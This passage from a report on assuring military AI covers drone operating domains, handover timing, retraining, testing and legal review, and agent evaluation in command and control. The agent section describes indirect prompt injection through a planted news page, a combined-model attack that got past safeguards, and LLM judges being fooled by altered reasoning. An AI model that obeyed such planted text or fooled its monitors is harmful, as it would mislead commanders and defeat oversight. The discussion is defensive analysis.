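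Conventional software can still limit the consequences of a wrong identification by preventing a weapon from firing outside an agreed area, after a set time or without an operator's confirmation. Within those limits, the force depends on the classifier and on whoever checks its output. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) recommends that a subject-matter expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions.

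### Handing over to a person

Handover works only if the warning comes early enough for a person to understand the situation and act. The University of York cites experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering. Drone operators may be faster or slower, but this figure is a useful starting point. In 35 seconds, the vehicle-spotting drone would fly 700 m, and a fighter at 400 knots would fly about 7.2 km.

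The warning time has to cover every delay:

warning needed = time to detect the problem + time to send the alarm + time for the person to take control

If detection takes three seconds, transmission takes one and takeover takes 35, a drone flying at 20 m/s must begin the handover 780 m before the boundary. It can do this for an edge drawn on a map but not for sudden jamming, and a convincing decoy may produce no warning.

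Much of the delay comes from a loss of situation awareness. An operator who has watched a system run normally for hours first has to work out where it is, what it was doing and which functions have failed. People are poor at monitoring when little happens, and they lose skills they rarely practise. Handovers tend to come in unusual conditions, when those skills matter most. The University of York also warns that an operator may override a system that is behaving safely, or that the operator and the system may both appear to be in control.

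The problem is worse when one operator supervises several drones, because a jammer or a fog bank can affect them all at once. If ten drones each need 35 seconds, the operator can't begin on the last one for more than five minutes. The good record of the X-62A's safety pilots is weak evidence for how well this arrangement would work, since they were trained test pilots on board a single aircraft.

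When the link is down, handover is impossible, so the fallback has to run on board. Sofia and colleagues want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own in this case, but they want people to keep authority over lethal force. It therefore seems reasonable to let a drone finish filming after it loses its link, but not to let it begin an attack that required an operator's confirmation. Aborting can also be dangerous, and the University of York accepts that continuing autonomously may be the safest option when no operator is available.

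### When is continuing worth the risk?

A simple rule compares the benefit of continuing with the expected cost of mistakes. Let V be the value of continuing, C the cost of an error and p the chance of one. Continuing is worthwhile only if V is greater than p × C, or

p < V / C

If continuing is worth 1 and an error costs 20, the chance of error must be below 5 per cent. Stopping may also cause harm, S, which continuing would avoid. The condition then becomes

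p < (V + S) / C

For a lorry that can park safely, S is close to zero and the limit stays at 5 per cent. If stopping an aircraft's control software would cause harm of 4, the limit rises to 25 per cent. The same software might therefore have to stop in a lorry but keep running in an aircraft.

The probability of an error, p, is hard to estimate outside the demonstrated domain. Inside it, testers can estimate p directly, and 59 tests without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 5 per cent. Outside it there are no such test results, and results from inside the domain are a poor guide. The accuracy of Shaya's radar model fell sharply on new scenes, while light fog barely affected Dario and colleagues' runway software. Neither the system's own confidence nor a monitor's alarm gives a reliable figure for p.

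One cautious answer is to assume that every output will be wrong. With p equal to 1, continuing is worthwhile only if C is less than V + S. Under this rule, the drone could keep recording video in fog, because a useless recording does almost no harm, but it could not keep sending target positions to artillery. The rule is too strict for functions that clearly still work, but it is a sensible default for those that nobody has tested.

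Legal duties towards civilians limit the rule. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks directed at civilians and requires forces to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. Planners must remove any option that breaches these duties before they compare values, however large V is. The law also requires forces to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage when they judge whether an attack is proportionate, but that judgement concerns a particular attack, so a value of C loaded before take-off cannot replace it.

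Sofia and colleagues go further, stating that the law requires "meaningful human control" over the use of force. States disagree about whether it does, and the Geneva Conventions do not contain the phrase. The UK Ministry of Defence forbids adopting an AI application if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. This would apply to a system for which neither stopping nor continuing is acceptable.

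### An opponent who triggers the fallback

An opponent may find it easier to trigger a fallback than to fool the system, which makes a good fallback more valuable. Suppose a normal flight of the vehicle-spotting drone is worth 1, a flight that stops is worth 0, and a flight that continues with reduced operation is worth 0.6. If natural conditions trigger the fallback on 10 per cent of flights, the average value is 0.90 with stopping and 0.96 with reduced operation. If an opponent raises that share to 70 per cent, the averages are 0.30 and 0.72. The benefit of reduced operation rises from 0.06 to 0.42, a sevenfold increase that peacetime tests would not reveal.

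The opponent can also exploit the rule for returning to normal. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the backup controller until a release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return to the primary controller as soon as it is safe. The University of York suggests holding the "outside" state for a minimum time to prevent rapid switching at a boundary. Without such a delay, an opponent can make a drone alternate between advancing and retreating by turning a jammer on and off, as the Ukrainian officer did. With a ten-minute delay, the force could lose ten minutes of surveillance to a one-second burst of jamming. Developers could use a short delay and limit the number of returns, for example by sending the drone home after the third lost link.

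An enemy may be able to exploit a system that continues in reduced form. Sofia and colleagues propose adjusting thresholds for acceptable risk during operation. If a drone responded to jamming by accepting less certain identifications, an enemy could jam it and then show it decoys. It would be safer for jamming to restrict what the drone may do without lowering the certainty required to identify a target. A drone that always retreats along the same path is also easy to ambush, so its route home should vary.

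### Temporary overrides

A commander may have good reason to use a system outside its approved domain, for instance when a base is under attack in fog. A temporary override enlarges the approved domain but leaves the demonstrated domain unchanged. In the decision rule, an emergency might raise V from 1 to 8 and the acceptable chance of error from 5 to 40 per cent, but it does not change the actual chance of error, which the commander still does not know.

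An override can be fairly safe if it only uses up a safety margin. The University of York gives the example of a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but whose software limits it to 12 km/h. Raising that limit to 15 km/h keeps the drone within its known ability, but raising it to 25 km/h does not. Raising only the wind limit is also better than turning off the whole monitor, which would remove the geographic boundary too.

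Armed forces have older arrangements for relaxing limits in an emergency. A naval "battle short" bypasses protective cut-outs so equipment keeps running in combat, even if it may overheat. British military aviation has had operational emergency clearances, which allow uses that the normal clearance does not. Anyone drafting a rule for AI should check the current regulations, particularly on who may authorise an exception, before relying on either precedent.

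Battle short is an imperfect model because overheating a pump mainly endangers the ship and its crew, whereas misidentifying a vehicle may endanger civilians who had no part in the decision. Overrides that risk the force's own equipment are therefore easier to justify than overrides of target identification.

The software also needs to recognise an override as an order. In the University of York's model of movements across the boundary, it is an error for a system to start operating autonomously outside its domain. Developers could add a separate override state that records who gave the order, which limit it lifts and when it expires. The order should expire automatically, because a busy commander may forget to cancel it. If commanders keep renewing the same override, they are in effect making a lasting change to the approved domain, which calls for new evidence and a formal decision.

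## How is a domain extended or narrowed after fielding?

A force can narrow a system's approved domain within hours, because a commander needs no new tests to stop using the system somewhere. Extending the domain takes longer, because someone has to collect data from the new conditions and test the system in them, and the responsible authority has to accept the results. The opponent may change methods again before this work is done.

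### One revision from start to finish

Suppose an enemy starts hiding lorries under a new kind of net, and the vehicle-spotting drone flies over them without reporting them. No single British or American rule assigns every step of the response, so the table combines British arrangements with published proposals. Its timings are illustrative.

| Step | Days | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
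| Report the change | 0–2 | Headquarters, from units' reports | Confirmed misses from several units |
| Restrict use for now | 2 | Commander | Reasonable suspicion |
| Collect and label new data | 2–9 | Project team | Pictures of many nets in varied places |
| Retrain or set a new limit | 9–10 | A named owner | Signs that retraining can help |
| Repeat old tests and add new ones | 10–17 | Testers independent of the developer | Results for each condition |
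| Update the assurance case | 17–18 | Project team, with an outside reviewer | A list of the claims affected |
| Approve | 18–20 | Risk owner, at a level that fits the risk | The updated case |
| Release in stages | From 20 | Commander and project team | A way back to the old model |

One unit's reports may be too few to show that a system has started missing more vehicles. Suppose each of 12 units normally learns of one missed vehicle every two months. By chance, a unit would learn of two or more in about 9 per cent of months, so its commander might reasonably ignore them. But if the 12 units together learned of 18 in a month instead of the usual six, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 months.

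Kwik (2025) describes a hypothetical case in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute. Several platoons use armed autonomous drones that mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in local clothing. Each platoon treats its own incident as an accident, and the drones stay in use for a month. Kwik therefore wants units to share reports with one another as well as with headquarters.

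The commander has to restrict use before anyone knows the exact cause. Kwik considers several responses reasonable, such as grounding the drones or flying them only after other reconnaissance has found no local civilians. Flying them whenever nobody in sight wore patterned clothing would be unreasonable, because at that stage the clothing is only a guess at the cause. Until there is better evidence, the commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation. With the new net, that could mean no longer treating a wood as empty when the drone reports nothing. Its reports of vehicles would still be useful.

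A restriction can also stop the collection of data that would help to fix the problem behind it. If the drone stops flying over woods, nobody collects pictures of them, so the project team may need flights that record the woods without anyone relying on the drone's reports.

People then have to label the pictures. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander of Scaleout describes software that selects the frames most likely to improve a model, such as those with unfamiliar objects. The software shortens the search for useful frames, but a person still has to label them. A drone pilot quoted in the British Army's *Strength in swarms* called supplying training images "a mammoth task".

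Retraining can help only if the pictures contain something that distinguishes a netted lorry from a bush. If trained analysts with plenty of time can't find the lorry either, narrowing the approved domain is the better choice. For example, the force could exclude netted vehicles until the drone has a thermal camera.

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the US policy institute CSIS, proposes that Responsible AI Senior Officers decide on routine retraining and send material changes up the approval chain. Each of the Ministry of Defence's major organisations now has such an officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

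The old assurance case assumed that the nets in the tests resembled those in use. The project team has to replace that assumption, add the new results and find every other claim that relied on the old model. The risk owner then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Release can begin in what Hellander calls shadow mode, where the new model runs beside the current one but crews receive only the current model's reports. After that, a few drones can use the new model before the rest. For example, a fault might make 10 per cent of the new model's reports wrong, and analysts might take a week to notice. If 60 drones each make 20 reports a day, releasing the model to all of them would produce 840 wrong reports in that week, compared with 42 if only three drones had it.

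### How many trials does a new condition need?

Reliability here means the share of trials in which the system succeeds. A system with reliability R passes n independent trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that reliability is at least R therefore need

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

rounded up. For 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, n is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. For 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence, it is 299. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need 93 and 473 trials.

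A system usually has to exceed the requirement by a wide margin to pass. One that succeeds 97 per cent of the time has only a 17 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance. A schedule that assumes no failures will often slip.

The next table shows how many new conditions a team could test if the opponent changed methods at regular intervals. It assumes that the team makes ten independent test flights a day, that the other steps take 14 days, and that the force wants to use each new model for at least half of the interval.

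| Opponent changes every | Days left for tests | Flights | New conditions tested to 95% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 7 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 28 | 280 | 4 | 0 |
| 26 weeks | 77 | 770 | 13 | 2 |

On a six-week cycle, the team could establish 95 per cent reliability in one new condition, out of the 15,552 combinations in the drone's domain. It could not establish 99 per cent reliability before the next change, because the 299 flights required take 30 days and the other steps take 14, a total of 44 days in a 42-day cycle.

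Testers can run a classifier on recorded pictures in minutes. But if the force has photographed only three of the new nets, 299 pictures of them are closer to three independent trials than to 299.

### When can earlier evidence count?

How much a force can reuse depends mainly on whether the model has changed.

| Change | What the force can reuse | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower limits, same model | Results from inside the new limits | A check that the drone or its crew can apply the limits |
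| New condition, same model | All earlier results | Tests in the new condition, including combinations with important old ones |
| Retrained model | Recorded test pictures, and results for parts that the model does not affect | New results for every condition |
| New camera | Results for parts that do not use the camera | New pictures and new results |

After retraining, testers can reuse the old pictures unless developers have trained on them. A pass is also weaker evidence when developers try many models and keep whichever passes. If they ran a separate set of 59 trials on each of 20 models with a true reliability of 95 per cent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one passed. Testers should therefore give the chosen model a final test that was not used to choose it.

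Earlier trials under similar conditions may count in part. If engineers can justify counting a trial with an old camouflage net as half a trial with the new one, 40 earlier successes would count as 20, and the team would need 39 new successes instead of 59. Engineers cannot derive that weight from the statistics, though. If the enemy designed the new net to defeat whatever made the old ones visible, the earlier trials may not count at all.

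### What can retraining damage?

The main danger of retraining is catastrophic forgetting. If all of the new examples show the new net, nothing in the training discourages a change that ruins recognition in fog, and an average score can conceal the loss. Suppose testers use 1,000 recorded pictures:

| Condition | Pictures | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicle, clear weather | 800 | 768 (96%) | 768 (96%) |
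| Plain vehicle, fog | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| New net, clear weather | 100 | 40 (40%) | 85 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 898 (89.8%) | 923 (92.3%) |

The model's average score rises by 2.5 percentage points, but its score in fog falls by 20 points. The model would still pass if the only requirement were a higher average.

To reduce forgetting, developers usually mix old examples with the new ones or train a new model from scratch on all of them. They can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier conditions. These methods do not rule out forgetting, and the mix of examples also affects performance. Shaya's radar model scored worse at one viewing angle after images from another angle replaced half of its training set. Each important condition therefore needs its own minimum score in regression testing.

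Small losses can also accumulate. If a rule allows each version to score one percentage point lower than the previous one, 12 updates could take the score from 95 to 83 per cent without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this.

New data also carry risks. Analysts who start from the old model's suggested labels may overlook the same vehicles it did. An opponent who knows that a force retrains on its own footage could drape nets over piles of branches so that the model learns to ignore nets. Checking a sample of labels against another source, such as reports from troops who visited the site, would help with both problems.

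### Fixed models, updates and learning in use

A force can keep a model fixed for years, replace it between missions, or let it learn during a mission. A fixed model is the easiest to assure, but an opponent has time to study it. In the Australian Army article *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues argue for updates between engagements and call adaptation during contact unrealistic with current technology.

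One proposal aims to let the army create, validate and deploy an update within 24 to 72 hours. An authority would first approve limits, such as the types of model allowed. A specialist unit could then make changes within those limits after testing them in a local simulator.

Such a timetable leaves room for very few flights. Even testing for the whole period, at ten flights a day, would allow only ten flights in 24 hours or 30 in 72 hours. If none failed, ten flights would support a reliability of only 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and 30 would support 90 per cent. An update made this quickly has to rely heavily on recorded pictures and on limits that keep the consequences of a mistake small.

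West and colleagues point to an existing model for the specialist unit, Australia's Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit, which already sends aircraft new data files as threats change. This is good evidence that a force can organise frequent updates, but weaker evidence that it can test retrained neural networks. An engineer who adds a radar signal to a library can inspect the entry and leave the others alone, whereas retraining may change a network's answer to any picture.

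Evidence from the field is limited. West and colleagues describe a case in mid-2022 in which Russian camouflage confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Volunteers retrained the model on new pictures, and a patch restored detection within days. The account is second-hand and includes no scores from before or after the patch. West and colleagues warn that such improvised changes lack quality checks and can leave drones in the same force with different software. They say their own army has no team assigned to modify these systems in the field and no standing process for approving rapid changes there.

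Ukraine has since organised the supply of data on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* describes a platform with constantly updated datasets. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that in September 2026 the UK gained access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform that holds more than five million labelled frames. Up to a dozen British companies will be able to train models there.

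Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its personnel. The delay could matter a great deal for recognising a net that appeared last week, though it matters little for learning what a tank looks like. British companies also can't download the dataset, so the UK will need either lasting access to the platform or its own test pictures if it wants to repeat the same tests after each update. In the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) identifies data as the main constraint on military machine learning.

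Learning during a mission would remove the delay but leave no chance to test the result. If 60 drones each learned from their own flights, the force would soon have 60 different models, and giving each one 59 trials would take 3,540 flights. An enemy could also influence what the drones learn by choosing what to show them. Hellander says that uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious assurance problems, and that small drones normally run a fixed model in flight and are retrained on the ground. His company sells software for this arrangement, but the argument does not depend on that. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise finds that people still have to fine-tune drone models for new environments.

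For target recognition, updates between missions therefore seem the best choice.

### Keeping the assurance case current

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for the US Department of Defense, where several of them work. It has three phases:

1. Prepare: the developers state their claims about the system, the evidence each claim needs, and who will review it.
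2. Establish: they test and improve the system until the people responsible accept the assurance case.
3. Maintain: they monitor the system, manage changes such as retraining, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they find a possible new risk.

The developers must write the rules for the framework's last phase during its first phase. For the vehicle-spotting drone, someone would have to decide before fielding which reports from units should lead to a new assessment. Kapusta and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough or who should decide, and they accept that practical use will need more detail. They report no trial of the framework.

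A dynamic assurance case goes further by connecting claims to data from the system in use. One claim might be that the drone finds at least 90 per cent of friendly vehicles with position trackers. If the measured figure fell to 80 per cent, software would mark that claim and every larger claim that depended on it as unsupported. This would quickly show what a change had affected. But the software can monitor only assumptions that someone has written down and can measure. Dynamic assurance cases exist mainly as research prototypes.

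Medical regulation offers a method with more practical experience behind it. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a plan for future changes along with the device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, though any other change may need one.

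A similar plan for the drone might allow developers to add new types of net if the camera, the list of vehicle types and the drone's use stay the same. It could require 59 successful trials with the new net and set a minimum score for every old condition. Most of the argument about what evidence is adequate would then happen before the enemy's net appeared. The FDA has authorised devices with such plans, so the method works in practice, but an enemy may adapt to the drone, whereas diseases do not usually change in response to a scanner. A military plan can cover a new net more easily than a deception that nobody has thought of.

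Kwik believes that no review before fielding can be final, and therefore proposes iterative assessment. Reviewers would treat their approval as provisional, collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval as they learned more. Meanwhile, commanders would impose their own restrictions, because revising a formal review would probably take longer than the month in the drone example. Kwik notes that similar reviews are common in commercial software and drug certification, and that military doctrine already includes parts of the approach, such as assessment after an attack. In practice, forces often give these assessments too few resources and check whether the attack hit its target, not whether it harmed civilians. Kwik supports the complete framework with hypothetical cases, not a military trial.

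### Fast fielding or fuller testing?

The best argument for speed is that, while testers work, crews either keep using a model that is known to fail or have no model. West and colleagues expect the side that improves more often between contacts to gain the advantage. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often for a full qualification each time. Britain has already shortened the buying stage for some software. A route that opened in April 2026 aims to complete it in three months, whereas contracts worth over £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award.

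The best argument for fuller testing is that an update can put the same fault into every drone at once. Unlike a damaged lens, which misleads only one drone's crew, a faulty model misleads every crew, and an opponent who finds the fault can exploit it against any drone with the update. The fault is also harder to correct after release. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the US research centre CNAS, stresses that errors cost least to fix early in development.

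People disagree partly because they compare the new model with different things. Showing that it is better than the current model can take much less evidence than showing that it is good. Suppose 20 of every 100 lorries are under the new net. The current model finds 8 of these (40 per cent) and 72 of the other 80 (90 per cent), or 80 in total. Tests have shown that the new model finds 16 of the 20 netted lorries (80 per cent). To match the current model's total, it needs to find only 64 of the other 80 (also 80 per cent).

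Fourteen successes in a row would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence, and testers could fly them in two days. But a model that finds 90 per cent would succeed 14 times in a row less than a quarter of the time, so testers should plan for some misses and more flights. The test would still be much shorter than 299 flights, and for a surveillance drone it may be enough to justify a limited release.

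The comparison covers only missed vehicles. For a weapon, mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one matters more than missing a vehicle. Showing that this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of cases takes 299 trials without an error. The current model is also a poor standard for a weapon, because the force can choose to use neither model. A sensible policy would therefore allow quick updates for systems that inform people who can check the output, and require fuller tests for systems that attack.

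Some testing could also be faster without being less thorough. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash does not endanger a crew.

### What should the contract include?

A force that does not control the model or the data may be unable to revise a domain at all. According to CSIS, standard British defence contract terms cover patents, designs and technical documents, but developers of those terms did not have training data or a model's internal numbers in mind. The brief makes these proposals for new contracts:

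- Triggers for a retraining decision, such as falling performance, operators' incident reports or a change in the environment, with a named person responsible for the decision.
- A faster route for routine updates, with full requalification for material changes.
- Dedicated funds for monitoring, evaluation and retraining throughout the system's service.
- Copies of the data and the model with a neutral third party, in case the supplier fails or refuses access.
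- Minimum notice before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service.

CSIS counts retraining on new operational data within the same domain as routine, and a new model architecture, a new operational domain or a different level of risk as material. The new net doesn't fit clearly into either category. The approved domain already includes "netting", so a developer could call the update routine even though the tests never covered this net. It would be safer to ask whether the change goes beyond the demonstrated domain. If it does, the team should at least test the new condition, even if the rest of the approval can stay in place.

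The notice period matters because a supplier who changes a model without telling the force makes the earlier test results unreliable. A force could also reserve the right to refuse an update and keep the previous version. CNAS also wants suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI that raises new assurance concerns, since testers can't plan regression tests for a component they don't know about. West and colleagues would ban closed designs that prevent changes in the field. A ban would help a force act quickly but might deter companies that depend on keeping their technology private.

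### When does a weapon need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The text does not clearly require another review after adoption, but some states' policies do. Kwik cites Australia's, which covers modifications to existing weapons, and Britain's, which covers any change in a system's use or capability.

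Under a related US rule, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside the earlier approval.

Suppose an armed drone has approval to attack tanks. Retraining it to recognise the same tanks under a new net would probably not need a new American senior review if its behaviour stayed within what the officials had approved. The case for a new review would be much stronger if lorries were added to its targets, because civilians use lorries too. British policy might require a new legal review in both cases, since finding tanks under a new net could count as a change in capability. Lawyers would therefore benefit from a list of changes that the original review already covers, like the plans for medical devices.

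The vehicle-spotting drone carries no weapon, so it is less clear whether Article 36 applies. States and lawyers disagree about whether software that helps people choose targets is a means or method of warfare. If crews began sending the drone's reports straight to artillery, the case for a legal review would be stronger, even if the model stayed the same.

Most rules also require a new review only when the weapon or its use changes. In Kwik's clothing example, neither had changed. The force had discovered a fault that was in the model from the start. Kwik argues that such a discovery should reopen the review, but presents this as a recommendation, not as existing law. The reviewers might keep the drones in service but ban them from regions where people wear the patterned clothing. Until they decide, only the commander's own restriction would protect people there.

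## Can a domain be set for general-purpose models and agents?

A force can set a domain for a general-purpose model if it gives the model a narrow role, but nobody has shown how to set one for everything such a model can do. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, take instructions in ordinary language and can attempt almost any task involving text, and often pictures and code. An agent is software that runs such a model in a loop to plan a task, use tools such as databases and sensors, and act on the results without a person directing each step.

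### Why the boundary is harder to state

The vehicle-spotting drone's domain had eight attributes with a few values each, but language can't be divided up as neatly. A commander could ask a planning agent to keep a supply route open in thousands of ways, and two wordings that mean the same to a staff officer might produce different plans. Testers can restrict the topic, but they can't place wordings on a scale as they can with height or light.

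Agents also choose what they read and which tools they use. If an agent picks one of ten tools at each of eight steps, there are 100 million (10⁸) possible sequences of tools, before counting what it asks each one. An agent may treat text it finds as an instruction. An opponent who knew that the agent searched local news sites could publish a page with an instruction to ignore reports from a certain port. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A format check would not reveal the attack, because the page contains only ordinary text.

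Mistakes can build up over a long task. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds 82 per cent of the time and a 50-step task 61 per cent. In practice the steps are not independent, because each starts from the result of the one before, so testers have to measure success over the whole task.

Finally, an agent that keeps notes between tasks may respond differently to the same request a week later. Its memory is then one of the conditions that affect performance, and it changes with each use.

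### A review of 240 testing practices

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether established test methods are adequate for agentic AI systems used in command and control. Command and control is the work of directing forces, which includes planning, coordinating units and tracking the situation. The team screened 26 public documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a metric, protocol or required procedure as a practice if the document made clear what was being examined, at what stage and against what criterion.

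For each method, the team worked out what it takes for granted about the system under test. This produced eight assumptions, and the team argues that agents weaken all of them:

| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together new sequences of actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources |
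| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | It can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step depends on the last, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without any declared change |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
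| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text, which has no fixed specification |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents can be opaque and work faster than a person can check |

The team illustrates the first assumption with an agent that recommends where to send units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while another moves the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force commits to its attack. Testers who sort behaviour by type of order would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

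Tests of single agents can be just as misleading about a group, because models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. Because the attack was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often a military team of agents would fail.

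The team thinks the weak point is the argument that connects the evidence to the claims in the assurance case. Even if testers followed every procedure and recorded every result correctly, the results might provide little evidence about the agent in service.

The study is good evidence of a gap in published test practice, but weak evidence of how often fielded agents fail. The team ran no tests. It inferred the problems from descriptions of the methods and agents, and also interviewed about a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

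The study identifies human supervision as a problem but does not assess how to solve it. That would take experiments with people, and judging whether operators trust an agent too much requires first measuring how reliable it is. Approval rates are a poor substitute because they rise both when an agent improves and when officers stop reading its recommendations. Richard and colleagues therefore want forces to record how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

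### What the next watch inherits

Memory can change an agent's behaviour while its software stays the same. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It combines radar and acoustic data with reports from aircraft and allies, and it chooses which source to query next. When the crew changes shifts, the incoming officer inherits this picture, including the agent's own inferences, which the agent does not mark as different from observations.

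Suppose radar picks up a slow contact near an island at 2 am. The agent infers that it is a fishing boat and stores that conclusion. A new watch takes over at 6 am, and an hour later the contact turns towards the task group at 18 knots. An agent with an empty memory would have asked a patrol aircraft to take a look, but this one has already recorded the contact as a fishing boat, so it queries other sources instead. The new officer sees the label "fishing boat" and has no way of knowing that nobody has ever seen the vessel.

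The agent's action depends on three things:

action = f(v, x, m)

where v is the software version, x the current inputs and m the memory. Testers examined f(v, x, m₀), with the starting memory m₀. By 7 am the task group is relying on f(v, x, m₁). Version control tracks v, which has not changed, so it gives no reason to retest. Statistical monitors of the inputs track x, and a radar contact is a perfectly normal input. The change is in m, which neither of them checks. The approved domain is the same as before, but the demonstrated domain may have shrunk, because all the test results came from an agent with a different memory.

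Wrong inferences can also accumulate. If the agent stores 20 inferences in each four-hour watch and 5 per cent are wrong, it will hold 120 after a day, about six of them wrong. A recommendation that relies on ten of these inferences has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one that is wrong, if the errors are independent.

Restarting the agent with an empty memory would restore the tested conditions, as a restart reset Patriot's clock, but the new watch would lose the picture the agent is there to provide. Memory is also harder to predict than a steadily growing clock error, because a stored inference may have no effect for days and then a large one.

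The developers could have the agent store the source and time of each conclusion, so that the officer sees "type inferred from radar at 2 am". Richard and colleagues find that developers rarely record this kind of information. Correcting a mistake is also harder than deleting one note, because by the time a lookout identifies the vessel, the agent may have copied "fishing boat" into a summary, and another agent may have used that summary to plan a patrol.

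### Which claims can be recovered?

Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that an agent is safe or reliable with ten narrow ones. Three concern specification: the agent has a limited role, testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks the most consequential actions against rules before they happen. Three concern stability: testers can tell a real change from normal variation, trace its cause, and correct every affected memory in time. The other four apply to groups of agents. Testers would have to re-establish for the whole group any evidence they have about its parts, observe what agents pass to each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

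The team thinks four claims are within reach once the methods mature: a limited role, judgement of the whole path to an answer, rules that software can enforce, and a measured range of normal variation. It found no method validated for agents in command and control, but some of the remedies have much more behind them than others:

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Bounded role | In use for automated driving; a proposal for command and control |
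| Rules checked before execution | Tested on civilian agents in a narrow range of conditions |
| Repeated runs | Common in research on agents; no agreed limits for military use |
| Frozen reference copy | A proposal, with no trial cited |
| Expiry conditions for evidence | Modelled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power; a proposal for agents |

A bounded role is the closest thing an agent has to an ODD. The naval agent's role might be to report contacts in one sea area using five named sources, with no authority to redirect aircraft. US Army Cyber Command is trying something similar with agents that help defend its networks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, staff train the agents for particular jobs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. The agents start with basic permissions,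 people check their work, and the command plans to loosen the limits in steps. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that none of the agents had yet strayed. He did not say how many tasks they had performed, so it is hard to tell how much this record proves.

An agent can act outside its written role, so the rules need software to enforce them. When the naval agent tries to redirect an aircraft, a conventional program can block the command unless an officer has approved it. As with runtime assurance on aircraft, the program can enforce the limit, but it can't check whether the contact is really a fishing boat. It also can't enforce an instruction such as "support the commander's intent", because no one can turn that into a precise rule.

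Judging the whole path to an answer is laborious because one task can involve dozens of steps, so researchers use language models as judges. These judges are easy to manipulate. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

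Testers can measure how much an agent varies when nothing has changed by giving it the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory. If it succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, they would need about 80 runs before a change and 80 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 60 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 70 per cent would take about 290 runs before and 290 after. Researchers often overlook this variation. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal difference between runs.

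A frozen reference copy could reveal changes that version control misses. The force keeps a copy of the agent with its original software and starting memory, and regularly runs it on a sample of the inputs that the working agent received. If analysts run the copy twice and its decisions differ in nine cases out of 100, then 12 differences between the copy and the working agent are hardly a warning, but 40 would be.

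A person has to examine the disagreements, because even a real difference may be an improvement in the working agent. For example, it may have correctly identified a ship yesterday that the copy has no record of. Also, if the copy queries a source that the working agent never consulted, there may be no recorded answer to return.

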